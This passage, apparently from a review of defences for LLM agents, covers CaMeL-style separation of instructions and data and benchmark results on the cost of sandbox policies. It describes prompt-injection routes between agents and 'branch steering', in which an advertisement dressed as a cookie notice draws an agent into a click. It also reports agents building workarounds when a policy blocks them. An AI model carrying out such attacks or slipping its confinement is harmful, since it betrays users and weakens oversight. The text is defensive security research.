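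The 0.2% of attacks that still succeeded all used the same gap in that design. When one agent passes work to another, it can include untrusted text in its instructions. The second agent treats the whole message as a request from its user, so its planner reads the attacker's words. Multi-CaMeL fixes this by sending instructions and data separately, and the interpreter blocks anything from a tool's output from entering the instructions. With this change no attack succeeded, but task success on the maintenance benchmark fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

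Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, because they normally look at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner plan in advance for many possible screens. A typical plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo, and many of the 40 dealt with routine obstacles such as cookie notices. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without the restriction.

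An attacker may be able to choose which of the existing branches in such a plan the agent takes, even though they can't add a new one. For example, if the plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click on it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies do little to prevent it, because a click has no fixed meaning for them to check.

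### Do people switch confinement off because it blocks their work?

A protection only works if users leave it on. Bellovin worried that an employee who wanted to play a game would turn off the firewall on their own machine, and suggested signing the policy file and making it awkward to replace. Users of coding agents are more tempted to disable protections because they want the agent to finish its task. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent access to all their files and constantly approving its actions.

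Few developers would keep a setting that prevents a quarter or a third of the work. But the losses in HarnessSecurity-Bench may support the objection less than they seem to, because its tasks deliberately included steps that needed the network or changed files, and the settings blocked those steps outright. Other work is still possible under such settings. For example, a read-only agent can review a program even though it can't fix it.

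Boundary-Bench gives a better idea of the drawbacks of moderate limits. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a general benchmark for agents that work through a command line. Under the strictest policy, success fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 points, depending on the agent, and the cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbids.

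On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate fell as follows:

| Policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | 72.5% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% |
| No administrator rights, limited files and limited network | 65.1% |

Most of the loss came from taking away administrator rights. Also limiting files and the network added only 1.8 points to the loss, although some tasks that these limits would have blocked had probably failed already. Working with access to only 205 useful domains is evidently much easier than working with no network at all.

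The loss was also concentrated in tasks where the benchmark's own solution breaks a rule. On the 50 of 82 tasks where that solution still worked under the strictest policy, the agents did about as well as before. On the other 32, their success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could therefore test its routine jobs under a policy before giving them to an agent, to find out which ones need an exception.

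Part of the extra cost might be avoidable. The agents learned of the restrictions only through errors. In the runs the researchers examined closely, nearly all the added cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source because the agent couldn't install it normally. An agent that knew the limits beforehand might choose a permitted method sooner, but Boundary-Bench didn't test this. It also didn't measure how many attacks the policy stops.

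Neither benchmark counted how many people switch their protections off, so the objection is plausible but untested. The design of a limit does affect how tempting it is to switch off. HarnessSecurity-Bench also tested what happens when a user marks a project folder as untrusted. Gemini CLI did not start, so a user who needed the work done would have had to trust the folder. The other four harnesses in that comparison ignored only some of the folder's contents. They completed every task, and attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.
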